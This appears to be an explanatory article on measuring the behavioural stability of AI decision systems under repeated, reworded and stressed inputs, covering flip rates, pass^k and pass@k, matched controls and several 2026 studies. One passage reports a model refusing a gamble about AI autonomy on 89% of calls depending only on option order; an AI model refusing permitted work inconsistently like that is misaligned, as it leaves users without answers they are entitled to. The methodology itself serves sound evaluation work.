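# Behavioural stability of AI decision systems under repeated stress inputs and how to measure it

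## What stability under repeated stress means, and how it differs from accuracy

An AI decision system is behaviourally stable if its decision stays the same when someone repeats the situation, rewords it, makes it harder or disputes the answer, provided that none of these should change the answer. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of decisions that are correct, averaged over situations and repetitions. A system that is accurate on average can still approve a refund on Monday and refuse the same refund on Tuesday, and a stable system can give the same wrong answer every time. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many evaluations report only the average success rate, too often from a single run, which cannot show whether decisions change between runs.

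A decision system is a model, alone or with its tools and instructions, that outputs a decision such as a label, a score, a choice or an action. A case is one situation the system must decide on, and a run is one execution of the system on one case. For example, a system might read insurance claims and answer "pay", "refuse" or "refer to a person". One claim with its documents is a case, and feeding that claim to the system five times makes five runs. A stress input makes the case harder to handle, through noise, rewording, faults, pressure or repetition alone.

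If four of the five runs end in "pay" and one in "refuse", the decision has flipped. A flip is a change of decision between two runs, two levels of difficulty or two turns of a conversation on the same case. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which a flip occurs, and it means little unless the tester states which comparisons were made, because the result depends on them. Comparing every run with every other gives ten pairs, of which four disagree, so the flip rate is 40%. Comparing only the first run with each later run gives 25%, or 100% if the odd run was first.

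### Why the same input can produce different answers

A conventional program that applied written rules to a claim would return the same answer each time. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the draw on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different word early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different decision at the end.

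At a temperature of zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but its answers can still differ between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists sources of this variation. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order may depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling and on how the chip schedules its work. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. A system with tools can also vary because a search engine or database may return something new on the second run.

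### Four patterns of repetition

A tester can repeat a case in several ways, and a good result in one does not imply a good result in the others. In identical repetition, the tester runs exactly the same case several times in the same configuration. This measures run-to-run consistency, the part of stability that concerns how far separate runs of the same case agree. With equivalent variants, the tester changes something that should not matter, such as the phrasing of the request or the order of the options, and checks whether the decision changes. With rising severity, the tester makes the case harder in fixed steps, called severity levels, for example by making the scan of a claim form blurrier or causing more of the system's database queries to fail.

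Pressure that accumulates within one session differs from pressure across separate runs because the system still has the earlier turns in its context. If a claimant disputes a refusal five times in one conversation, the fifth reply depends on the four before it, so the replies can't be treated as separate runs. The tester has to look for drift, a change in behaviour that builds up over successive turns or inputs, and for recovery, the return to the original behaviour after the stress ends.

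*ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes similar distinctions for agents (models that act through tools). It separates consistency on identical inputs, robustness to reworded instructions with the same meaning, and tolerance of faults such as timeouts and partial responses. It notes that an agent may be consistent under ideal conditions but brittle under perturbation. Getting the same answer a hundred times to one wording of a claim therefore reveals very little about how the system will treat the next claimant, who will phrase it differently.

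Psychologists faced a similar problem with questionnaires and have names for two of these patterns. Test-retest reliability is the degree to which the same questionnaire, given twice, yields the same result, which corresponds to identical repetition. Parallel-forms reliability is the degree to which two versions meant to measure the same thing agree, which corresponds to equivalent variants. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to language models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They offered each model a choice between a gamble, worth 20 units of an invented currency with probability one half and nothing otherwise, and a sure amount of between 5 and 15 units. They repeated each of the eleven choices 50 times and used the answers to calculate the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it has no preference between the two options. They then measured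 how much this figure varied over repeated runs of one prompt, and how far it moved when they changed the wording, the order of the options or the answer format.

Both measures are spreads, so a lower number means a steadier model. On repeated runs, Claude Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 0.312 units, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all stayed below 0.04. Depending on the kind of alteration, the certainty equivalent of Opus 5 moved by 0.43 to 1.46 units, and that of the other three by at most 0.19. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable", which contradicts its own numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol is a small example of why the two measures should be kept separate. It barely varied from run to run, and reordering the options did not change its certainty equivalent, but changing the answer format shifted it by 0.185 units.

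In measurement science, the matching term for identical repetition is repeatability, the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same thing, with the same instrument, under the same conditions and within a short time. For a decision system, those conditions include the model version and the instructions. Running a claim ten times in an afternoon with both unchanged tests repeatability, but running it again three months later, after the vendor has updated the model, does not. Pressure within a session has no good counterpart in measurement science or psychology, since psychologists who retest people try to keep the first sitting from influencing the second.

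### What stability is not

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its rate of success. In a well-calibrated system, decisions marked as 80% certain are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues treat calibration as part of predictability, which they measure separately from consistency. The separation is sound, because calibration is measured across many decisions and does not show whether a second run of the same case would produce the same decision.

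Agreement between retrained models is also a separate property. If a developer trains a model twice by the same procedure, with a different random start or a fresh sample of data, the two models may have equal test scores yet decide individual cases differently. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, illustrates this with thermometers that rely on learned models. Two of them may each pass the standard checks but give readings that differ by an amount that varies with the temperature. In physics this would count as a measurement failure rather than noise.

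Žliobaitė argues that models retrained by the same procedure can disagree even when they generalise well, are well calibrated and are robust. Robustness concerns a single model m, whose output m(x) must stay close to m(x + δ) for every tolerable disturbance δ of the input x. Retrained models agree on an observation if any two models m₁ and m₂ from the same training procedure assign it about the same value. Behavioural stability, like robustness, is a property of one fixed system, so a favourable result for last year's version is weak evidence about the version that replaced it.

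### Three systems on a hundred cases

Suppose three systems each decide the same 100 cases repeatedly. System A gets the same 80 cases right on every run and the same 20 wrong. System B has a 0.8 probability of being right on each case, independently on each run. System C gets the same 60 cases right on every run.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
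| Probability that two runs of a case agree on correctness | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| pass^5 (all five runs succeed) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 (at least one of five succeeds) | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five runs | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

A tester cannot distinguish system A from system B by running the 100 cases once. A scores 80, and B averages 80 with a standard deviation of 4, so a score of 77, 80 or 83 would be ordinary for B. If the tester runs B again, the total will again be near 80, but about 32 of the individual decisions will have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This is because two runs of B are both right on a case with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree on correctness with probability 0.68. If the system has only two labels to choose from, the runs also agree on the decision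 with probability 0.68. With more labels, two wrong runs may give different answers, so agreement on the decision can fall below 0.68.

Stated confidence would not distinguish A from B either. If both report 80% confidence in every decision, both are perfectly calibrated over the 100 cases, even though one never changes its decisions and the other changes them all the time.

The measures pass^k and pass@k do separate them. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") for work that needs reliability. It is the probability that k independent runs of a case all succeed, averaged over the cases. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds. It suits work in which somebody can easily check the results and keep the one that passes, as programmers do with automatic tests of code. When every run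 reaches a customer, pass^k is more relevant. For B, pass^5 is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33, and pass@5 is one minus 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.9997. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a low pass^k relative to pass@k suggests that success "depends heavily on stochastic exploration", or luck.

The choice of measure can also change which system looks better. B is much more accurate than C, and it still leads at k = 2, by 0.64 to 0.60. At k = 3, B drops to 0.51 while C stays at 0.60.

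A tester has to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. If c of a case's n runs succeeded, the estimate of pass^k for that case is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For pass@k, the tester calculates the same fraction for the failures and subtracts it from one. With six successes in eight runs, pass^5 is estimated at 6/56, or 0.11. The shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 0.24. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the shortcut gives too high an estimate on average because it counts the same observed run more than once.

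They also require the tester to compute the figure for each case before averaging. System A has a mean success rate of 0.8, and raising that mean to the fifth power would give a pass^5 of 0.33, when the true value is 0.80. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, adds that the estimate is the probability that all k fresh attempts succeed only if the attempts are independent and the configuration stays fixed, which rules out using five replies from one argumentative conversation.

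### Random errors and fixed errors

Milletarì and Kundu explain the difference between A and B by separating variation within cases from variation between them. If ρ is a system's probability of success on a particular case, the variation within cases, which is noise from run to run, is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), and the variation between cases is the variance of ρ. For A, every ρ is either 1 or 0, so the variation within cases is zero and the variation between them is 0.16. For B, every ρ is 0.8, so the variation within cases is 0.16 and the variation between them is zero. The total is 0.16 for both systems, which is why one run per case can't distinguish them. The two-run agreement in the table equals one minus twice the variation within cases.

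Voting can reduce random errors. If B runs each case five times and takes the majority, the result is wrong only when at least three of the five runs are wrong, and B's accuracy rises to about 0.94. More runs would raise it further. Voting doesn't help A, because all five runs make the same mistake. Even for B, voting has limits. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, the calculation assumes that errors on separate runs are independent, and voting can't reverse a claim payment that a run has already made.

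Another advantage of fixed errors is that a tester can find them. One checked pass through the 100 cases gives the tester a list of A's 20 failures. The tester can then look for what they have in common and send similar cases to a person. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that, among equally accurate models, failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks permit targeted debugging and deployment with guardrails, while failures on a different set each time do not. A list of 20 cases that B got wrong would be out of date by the next run, when B will get about 16 of them right.

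Real systems make both kinds of error, and some researchers have tried to measure the mix. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) adapts the statistical split of error into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is random. Statisticians normally estimate the two by training a model several times. The paper instead keeps one model and one task, and averages over random sampling of the output and over changes to the input, such as different worked examples in the prompt. It defines "error-incoherence" as the proportion of total error that is variance. Its main text uses a measure based on information theory, but ordinary squared error illustrates the same idea. By that measure, the proportion is zero for A and 80% for B (0.16 out of 0.20).

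The separation also works for rewording. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines how far models' probability judgments depart from the law of total probability, which relates an event's probability to its probabilities under each of several conditions. For a subset of items, the paper uses three wordings of the question and treats each departure as the sum of a fixed part for the item and a part that varies with the wording. Departures that scatter around zero point to instability, while departures that stay away from zero under every wording mean the judgments are incoherent, even if the model repeats them steadily. An average over one wording would not distinguish between the two.

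### The same contrast in real models

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) provides a close counterpart to the invented systems. The researchers ran eleven models eight times on each of 45 tasks from the audit of a company's accounts, such as checking recorded revenue against invoices and shipping records. A task counted as passed only if the finished spreadsheet met all the applicable criteria auditors had set for it. Five of the models cover the range of behaviour.

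| Model | Average success on one run | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average success rate and the same chance of passing a task at least once in eight attempts, so a buyer looking only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. But GLM-5.2 passed about one task in six on all eight attempts, whereas Kimi K3 failed every task at least once. Huang and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 with high reasoning effort and Kimi K3 with medium, so the results compare those configurations, not the models in general.

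Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra show the same contrast as C and B. Gemini had the lowest average of all eleven models, yet it succeeded on all eight runs more often than Astra, whose average was much higher. The table shows Astra at medium reasoning effort, and its average rose to 0.71 at the maximum setting. Some of the variation may also come from the grading, because Huang and colleagues used another language model to judge parts of the spreadsheets.

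In *Bank-World*, the two measures rank the models differently. On 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each, a Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and an Opus model on 17. But Opus succeeded on all eight attempts for six tasks, while Gemini did so for none.

### High agreement with modest accuracy

The opposite combination also occurs in practice, where a system gives nearly the same answers each time but is often wrong. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read what baseball fans wrote about a day at the ballpark and predict the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the day in the same survey. They ran the same prompt over the whole collection three times. Of the 11,020 records with a score on all three runs, 80.9% received the same score each time. Any two runs agreed exactly on 87% of records and were within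 one point of each other on 99.9%.

The headline accuracy figure of 67% uses a looser standard than the 80.9%, because it counts a prediction as correct if it falls within one point of the fan's own rating. When the same standard is applied to both, the model's predictions agreed with each other far more often than with the fans' ratings, at 87% against 36% for exact matches and 99.9% against 67% for matches within one point.

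This is mostly how system A behaves. The predictions were too low by 0.96 points on average in each of the three runs, so averaging the runs would not reduce the error. For example, one fan rated the day a 10 and wrote that everything was great except for the forty-dollar parking, and the model predicted 5 on all three runs. The errors follow a correctable pattern: predictions were 1.64 points too low on average for fans who gave a 7 or an 8, and 1.20 points too high for fans who gave 0 to 2. Hong and colleagues suggest a simple lookup from the predicted score to the rating that usually goes with it.

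It is debatable whether that 5 is a mistake. Hong and colleagues treat the fan's rating as a reference point rather than the truth, because a rating sums up the whole day while the written comment dwells on what stood out. This is plausible, but they concede that they cannot fully separate this explanation from the known tendency of language models to avoid the ends of a rating scale. The study comes from Dimension Labs, whose own data platform did the scoring.

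Some of their practical advice goes further than the evidence. They conclude that one scoring run is enough, which is reasonable for this prompt and this model if a one-point error does no harm. They also conclude that any later change in the scores must reflect a change in what fans write rather than drift in the instrument. Three identical repetitions with one model cannot establish that, because a slightly different prompt or a new version of the model might also change the scores.

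### Two objections

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They are responding to the objection that stability need not be measured because developers can work on accuracy and consistency will follow. The best model in the audit benchmark passed 69% of the time at the settings Huang and colleagues used for their main comparison.

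Even a very accurate system can be unstable over many runs. If a system has accuracy a and its runs are independent, the chance that two runs of a case disagree on correctness is between zero and 2a(1 − a). At an accuracy of 0.8 the maximum is 0.32, which B reaches. At 0.99 it is just under 0.02, so the objection nearly holds for a decision that someone makes once and checks. It does not hold for a system that meets the same kind of case all day. At an accuracy of 0.99, the probability that 100 runs of a case all succeed is 0.99 if the errors always fall on the same cases, and 0.37 if they occur at random.

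Another gap in the objection is that benchmark accuracy covers only the cases as the benchmark words them. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a model can do well on a benchmark and still degrade sharply when the input changes slightly. Even a perfect score on the original wording would leave equivalent variants, rising severity and pressure within a session untested.

Other critics doubt that consistency is worth having. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ten ideas every morning would be consistent but useless. Rabanser and colleagues accept this. They describe temperature as a dial between consistency and creativity, and let the people who deploy a system weight or drop the measures that conflict with its purpose. This does little to weaken the case for consistency in decision systems, because a claimant with a valid claim is owed the same answer on every run, whereas brainstorming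 does not aim at a single answer. The route to a decision can vary more, since two runs may examine the documents in a different order and still both end in "pay".

Mikaelson and colleagues use "consistency" to mean behaving the same way across substantial changes to a task, such as who bears the consequences. They allow that it may be undesirable when different situations call for different attitudes to risk. Stability, which they define as insensitivity to small, irrelevant changes, seems to them more generally desirable, though their results suggest some caution even about that. They think newer models have become more stable because they increasingly calculate a gamble's expected value and choose accordingly, which gives the same result however the question is put. In their realistic scenarios, they also found very stable behaviour where a bad outcome triggered a stated catastrophe, such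 as a bridge closure, and the models refused to gamble. They tentatively suggest that stability comes from having one clear rule to apply, whatever the rule may be, in which case stability does not show whether the rule is a good one.

The comparison of beneficiaries shows how much the assessment of stability depends on the tester's judgment. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 units when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person, so it took fewer risks for the person. A tester who believes the beneficiary should make no difference would record this as instability. Another who thinks a system should be more careful with other people's money would consider the shift correct, and would worry about the four models in the same experiment that made no distinction between beneficiaries. Both testers would have the same measurements, so a tester has to decide before the first run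 which changes should not affect the answer.

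## Choosing the stresses and the controls

Before the first run, a tester makes several choices, including which changes should not affect the answer and, more basically, what counts as the answer.

### What to compare

Two replies to the same claim can differ in every sentence and still both end in "pay", so a tester who compares texts will find far more change than one who compares decisions. Rane (2026) measured this difference in *Exact on Paper* by running a small language model, Qwen3 4B, on 3,380 test questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with the software always taking the highest-scoring token. Between one run and a restart of exactly the same set-up, 24.56% of the texts changed, as did 3.01% of the final answers and 1.38% of the grades (from right to wrong or the reverse).

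A stability test should usually compare the final answers. If a system wrongly refuses a valid claim on one run and wrongly refers it to a person on the next, it has made two different decisions, although a grader would mark both as errors. The tester also has to translate each output into the choice it stands for. Suppose a prompt offers a sure payment as option A and a gamble as option B, and a second version swaps them. A model that answers "A" to both has changed its choice, but a tester who compared only the letters would miss the change.

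Some outputs contain no decision. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models on 150 tasks that required them to call the right software functions with the right arguments. They counted malformed calls as failures but recorded them in a separate category. Malformed calls made up 30% of the failures of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, 7% of those of Llama 3.3 70B, and under 1% of those of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Better formatting might therefore help Llama 3.1 8B considerably but would do almost nothing for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their rule was that if they could not complete a task on even one run, they would drop it from every run, so that all comparisons would cover the same tasks.

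Refusals also need their own label. Mikaelson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a gamble and a sure option for how much autonomy an AI system should have. The model refused on 89% of calls when the prompt described the gamble first, and on 1% when it described the sure option first. A tester who discarded refusals as missing data would miss this very large effect of option order. Mikaelson and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis, which is reasonable for a study of attitudes to risk, and reported its refusals separately.

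The grader can also give the same output a different grade the second time. Rane regraded the stored outputs of three runs, and each of the 10,140 outputs kept its original grade, which rules out the grader as a source of change. This check takes little work, and it matters more when another language model does the grading.

### Changes that should matter

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced *CheckList*, a method for testing language software that includes the two kinds of change a tester needs. An invariance test changes the input without changing the correct label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the prediction in a stated direction and checks that it does. Both compare predictions with each other, so a tester can apply them to claims that nobody has assessed yet.

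For the claims system, the first list might include the order of the documents, the claimant's name and the politeness of the letter. The second might include an accident date moved outside the policy period, or a missing receipt that the claimant has now supplied.

The second list is necessary because a system that refuses every claim passes every invariance test. Its accuracy would reveal the problem if the tester had labelled cases that included valid claims, but the tester cannot measure accuracy without labels. The flip rate can still reveal it if the tester calculates the rate separately for changes of different strength, as *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) does. For strength s, the flip rate FR(s) is the fraction of cases with a change of that strength whose answer flipped. A useful system has a low rate for trivial changes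 and a high rate for changes that alter the facts, while a system that refuses everything has a rate of zero at every strength.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests both kinds of change on models that label content as safe or unsafe. When the policy went from strict to lenient, every flip went from unsafe to safe, as expected. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used a blunter check to confirm that their method could detect a real effect. They swapped the gender words in descriptions of patients and asked two Llama models whether the patient was male, so a working test should find flips. The answers flipped in 87% and 96% of cases.

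### Checking that the answer has not changed

A stress can change a case enough that a different decision becomes correct. If a blurred scan makes the date of the accident unreadable, "refer to a person" may now be the right decision, and a tester who has not checked whether the date is still readable will record a sensible referral as a flip.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, had doctors check this. Their models read descriptions of patients and decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Three doctors judged each version, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. For a stricter analysis, the researchers kept only the cases in which the doctors' majority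 recommendation was the same for both versions. They also recalculated the models' original accuracy on those cases, so the figures before and after the rewrite cover the same patients.

Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o lost 3.6 percentage points of accuracy on these cases, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the doctors gained 0.8. The comparison favours the doctors, because the filter removed every case in which their majority recommendation had changed. The models' losses are harder to dismiss, though Gourabathina and colleagues concede that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not make two descriptions medically equivalent. A rewrite might make a patient sound somewhat sicker without changing the doctors' recommendation.

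Most testers don't have ten doctors available, but if a written rule determines the answer, a program can confirm that the relevant facts are the same in both versions. Mikaelson and colleagues did something similar when they kept the payoffs and probabilities fixed and rewrote everything else.

### Fresh starts and recorded settings

A fresh run starts with an empty context, while a run with history keeps earlier cases in the context, where they may influence the next decision. Mikaelson and colleagues tested both by presenting their eleven choices either together in one context or each in a separate one. Switching between the two moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 units, its highest score in their stability test, and left those of the other three frontier models unchanged. Either arrangement is legitimate, but all runs in a comparison must use the same one.

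Giving an agent a fresh start may require resetting its environment as well as clearing its context. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, found that rerunning one condition changed the outcome of 12.1% to 14.3% of tasks. Some of that difference may come from the websites, which accumulated the effects of earlier runs instead of resetting. For a claims system with access to a database, a fresh start means restoring the database as well.

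The tester should also record the model version, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the instructions and the tools. A vendor can replace the model behind an unchanged name, so Chen and colleagues had their software stop the experiment if the provider reported a different model. For the same reason, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* records the audit date and collects new control runs alongside any new reruns. The reasoning setting can also affect the results. In the study by Mikaelson and colleagues, early OpenAI models took fewer gambles when they had to answer directly than when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking first.

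Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware has more settings to record. Rane stored the model's intermediate results for the text already processed (the "KV cache") as 8-bit numbers, which saves memory. Accuracy rose by a negligible 0.13 points, but 3.36% of the grades flipped, about twice as many as when only the order of the questions changed. Compared with one of the reference runs, 63 questions went from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong.

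### The matched control

Suppose a tester blurs the scans of 1,000 claims and finds that 8% of the decisions differ from those on the clear scans. The tester then runs the clear scans again as a matched control, which is a run identical to the stressed run except that the stress is absent. This time, 7% of the decisions differ from the first clear run. Most of the 8% would therefore have happened without blurring. The blur accounts for roughly one percentage point, or ten claims, which could easily be chance.

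Rane calls this difference the excess flip rate and calculates it for each question before averaging. It is a good first estimate, but it can mislead. Suppose a system with two possible decisions pays a claim with probability p on the clear scan and q on the blurred one, independently on each run. Two clear runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A clear run and a blurred run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The excess flip rate is the second probability minus the first, which equals (q − p)(1 − 2p).

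If p is one half, this is zero whatever the blur does, because a coin toss disagrees with any answer half the time. If p is 0.9 and the blur raises it to 1, the result is −0.08, even though the blur changed the system's behaviour. The tester can solve this problem by also running the blurred scans twice and subtracting the average of the two rates of self-disagreement, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), which leaves (p − q)². This is zero only if the blur makes no difference, and it is never negative, though sampling error can make an estimate of it negative.

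Each system needs its own control because systems differ in how much their decisions vary without stress. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models for verdicts on 2,939 moral scenarios and measured how much each model's verdicts varied when the text was unchanged, on a scale from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (evenly spread over the possible verdicts). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157. The same raw flip rate under stress would therefore be stronger evidence of an effect in GPT-4.1 than in DeepSeek V3.

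The choice of control can also change the conclusion. Rane made seven changes, one at a time, to the way the software runs the model. None of them would alter an answer if computers did exact arithmetic. With restarts as the control, three of the seven flipped more grades than noise would explain. But requests to a live service never arrive in the same order twice, and shuffling the order of the questions flipped 1.72% of the grades, compared with 1.38% for restarts. None of the seven changes clearly exceeded 1.72%. A single rerun is not enough for a control, because one pair of restarts differed on 25 questions and another on 62.

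Every edit that changes a fact also changes the wording. A rerun shows whether the edit had any effect, but not which of the two changes was responsible. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The 0.8-point difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the wording seems to explain nearly all of the changes that could have been mistaken for gender bias.

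For this comparison to be fair, the paraphrase has to alter about as much text as the edit it controls for. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate for one medical decision rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore had a language model paraphrase each case repeatedly until the share of altered tokens was within half a percentage point of the edit's share. To match a one-word gender swap, for example, the model changed a "somewhat" intense ache to a "fairly" intense one. The method worked for small edits but produced a match for only 43 of the 196 edits that altered more than a fifth of the text.

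Yang and colleagues then revisited *MedPerturb*, an earlier study that concluded that gender and tone influence language models more than they influence doctors. Of 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases, only five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller of two Llama models. When reruns were the control, 14 of 24 combinations of model, task and edit showed an effect, but 12 of these effects were no longer detected in the comparison with paraphrases. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference. The sample of 100 cases was also small, and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning makes the control too strict.

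*Sense and Sensitivity* has the same lead researcher as *MedPerturb* and uses the same four kinds of rewrite. It also checks the models against doctors, but none of its variants is a plain paraphrase. Its results are therefore good evidence that the models' recommendations change when those of most doctors do not, but weaker evidence that gender or tone in particular causes the change.

None of this shows that a system is stable. If a harmless paraphrase flips 14.1% of diagnoses and a rerun flips far fewer, the paraphrase flips are themselves a failure, whatever the patient's gender. To separate the causes, a tester can rerun the original, then run a neutral paraphrase and the targeted edit. The difference in flip rate between reruns and paraphrases measures sensitivity to wording, and the difference between paraphrases and the targeted edit measures sensitivity to the fact that was edited.

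In the function-calling test by Chen and colleagues, rewording a request changed the results far more than rerunning it. Over ten reruns at a temperature of zero, between 0.7% and 2.7% of tasks ever flipped. Small edits, such as removing extra spaces or putting labels around the request, produced differences with a standard deviation 11 to 58 times that of the reruns. Accuracy barely changed (71% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B) because different tasks passed under each wording. One of the four edits told the model to answer with a function call instead of prose, which could legitimately help a model that often produces malformed calls. But the two edits that added no instruction differed from each other about as much as the rest did.

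### A worked design

The experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues, who work with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, combines many of these design choices. The model again chooses between a sure payment of 5 to 15 units, called Tokens in the prompt, and an even chance of 20 or nothing. The researchers repeat the question 50 times at each of the eleven amounts, which gives 550 answers for every version of the prompt.

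The eleven sure payments range from below 10 to above 10, and crossing that point should change the choice. A player who cares only about the average payoff gambles when the sure payment is below 10 and takes it when it is above 10. The test would detect a model that took the payment every time, because that model would have no switching point in the range.

To find the switching point, the researchers calculate how often the model chose the sure payment at each amount x and fit the curve

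P(sure | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x))).

The certainty equivalent is the payment at which this curve crosses one half, −β₀/β₁. If a model always gambles when offered 9 or less and always takes a payment of 10 or more, the curve crosses one half at about 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat 9.49, rather than 10, as perfect risk neutrality.

They then vary the prompt in several ways:

- **Answer format:** multiple choice, free-form text or JSON, a structured format for data.
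- **Order:** the sure payment first or the gamble first.
- **Presentation:** all eleven amounts in one context or each in its own.
- **Structural rewrites:** 37 versions of the wording and layout, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50% chance", a table for plain lines, or the style of a legal document or a game show.
- **Semantic rewrites:** 31 versions with an added sentence, for example about who will see the answer or what the Tokens are worth.

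The study also tested the older OpenAI models with and without an explanation before the answer. It left the frontier models out of that comparison because several of them do not allow reasoning to be turned off. Each structural rewrite changes one thing, so any shift can be traced to that change. The appendix describes only 31 structural versions, counting the original, so anyone who repeats the study should confirm the number first.

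The score for repeated runs is a standard deviation. The researchers simulated 2,000 new sets of answers from the observed shares instead of repeating the whole experiment, fitted the curve to each set, and multiplied the spread of the results by √n to express it per play. The other scores are ranges, the highest certainty equivalent minus the lowest among the versions compared. All figures below are in Tokens.

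| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presentation | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Structural rewrites | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic rewrites | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

Higher scores mean less stability, as a chart caption in the paper's appendix confirms. Opus 5 is therefore the least stable of the four on every measure, although the main text says it is the most stable.

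Chance alone tends to widen a range as more versions are compared, but it explains little of the result for Opus 5. If n is the 50 repetitions, a standard deviation of 0.312 implies a standard error of about 0.04 Tokens for each fitted certainty equivalent. Thirty or so versions with no real difference between them would then typically span about 0.18 Tokens, far less than the 0.86 and 0.91 in the table.

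The zeros should be read with more caution. The sure payments go up in steps of one, so a model's sharp switching point could move from 9.1 to 9.9 without changing any answer. The scores for structural and semantic rewrites also leave out the 20% of versions that vary most, which is six or seven versions of each kind. A stability test should report those versions too, since they may include the wording that breaks a system.

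The result also holds only for this gamble. In a separate experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk at $10, but at $10 million it accepted a sure amount about 8% below the gamble's average payoff. They count this as a change in the task rather than instability, but a reader who saw only the zeros in the table might have expected the model to treat every gamble alike.

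### When an added sentence is relevant after all

It is hard to argue that some of the semantic rewrites are irrelevant to the choice. One states that the Tokens convert to compute credits for the model, and another that they matter very little because this is a throwaway round. A player might reasonably choose differently after reading either. Elsewhere in the same paper, linking Tokens to extra computer processors counts as a substantial change to the task, and that change shifted Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.51 Tokens when the model was choosing for itself.

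The structural rewrites have a similar problem. They are supposed to keep the information constant, but two of them add the sentence "YOUR goal is to maximize YOUR Tokens," an instruction that the original prompt lacks. Mikaelson and colleagues found that adding a goal of this kind caused most of the instability in some of their realistic scenarios.

Some of Opus 5's movement under rewriting may therefore be a sensible response to new information. This does not explain its shift of 0.95 Tokens when the two options changed places, because the order of the options gives no information about their value.

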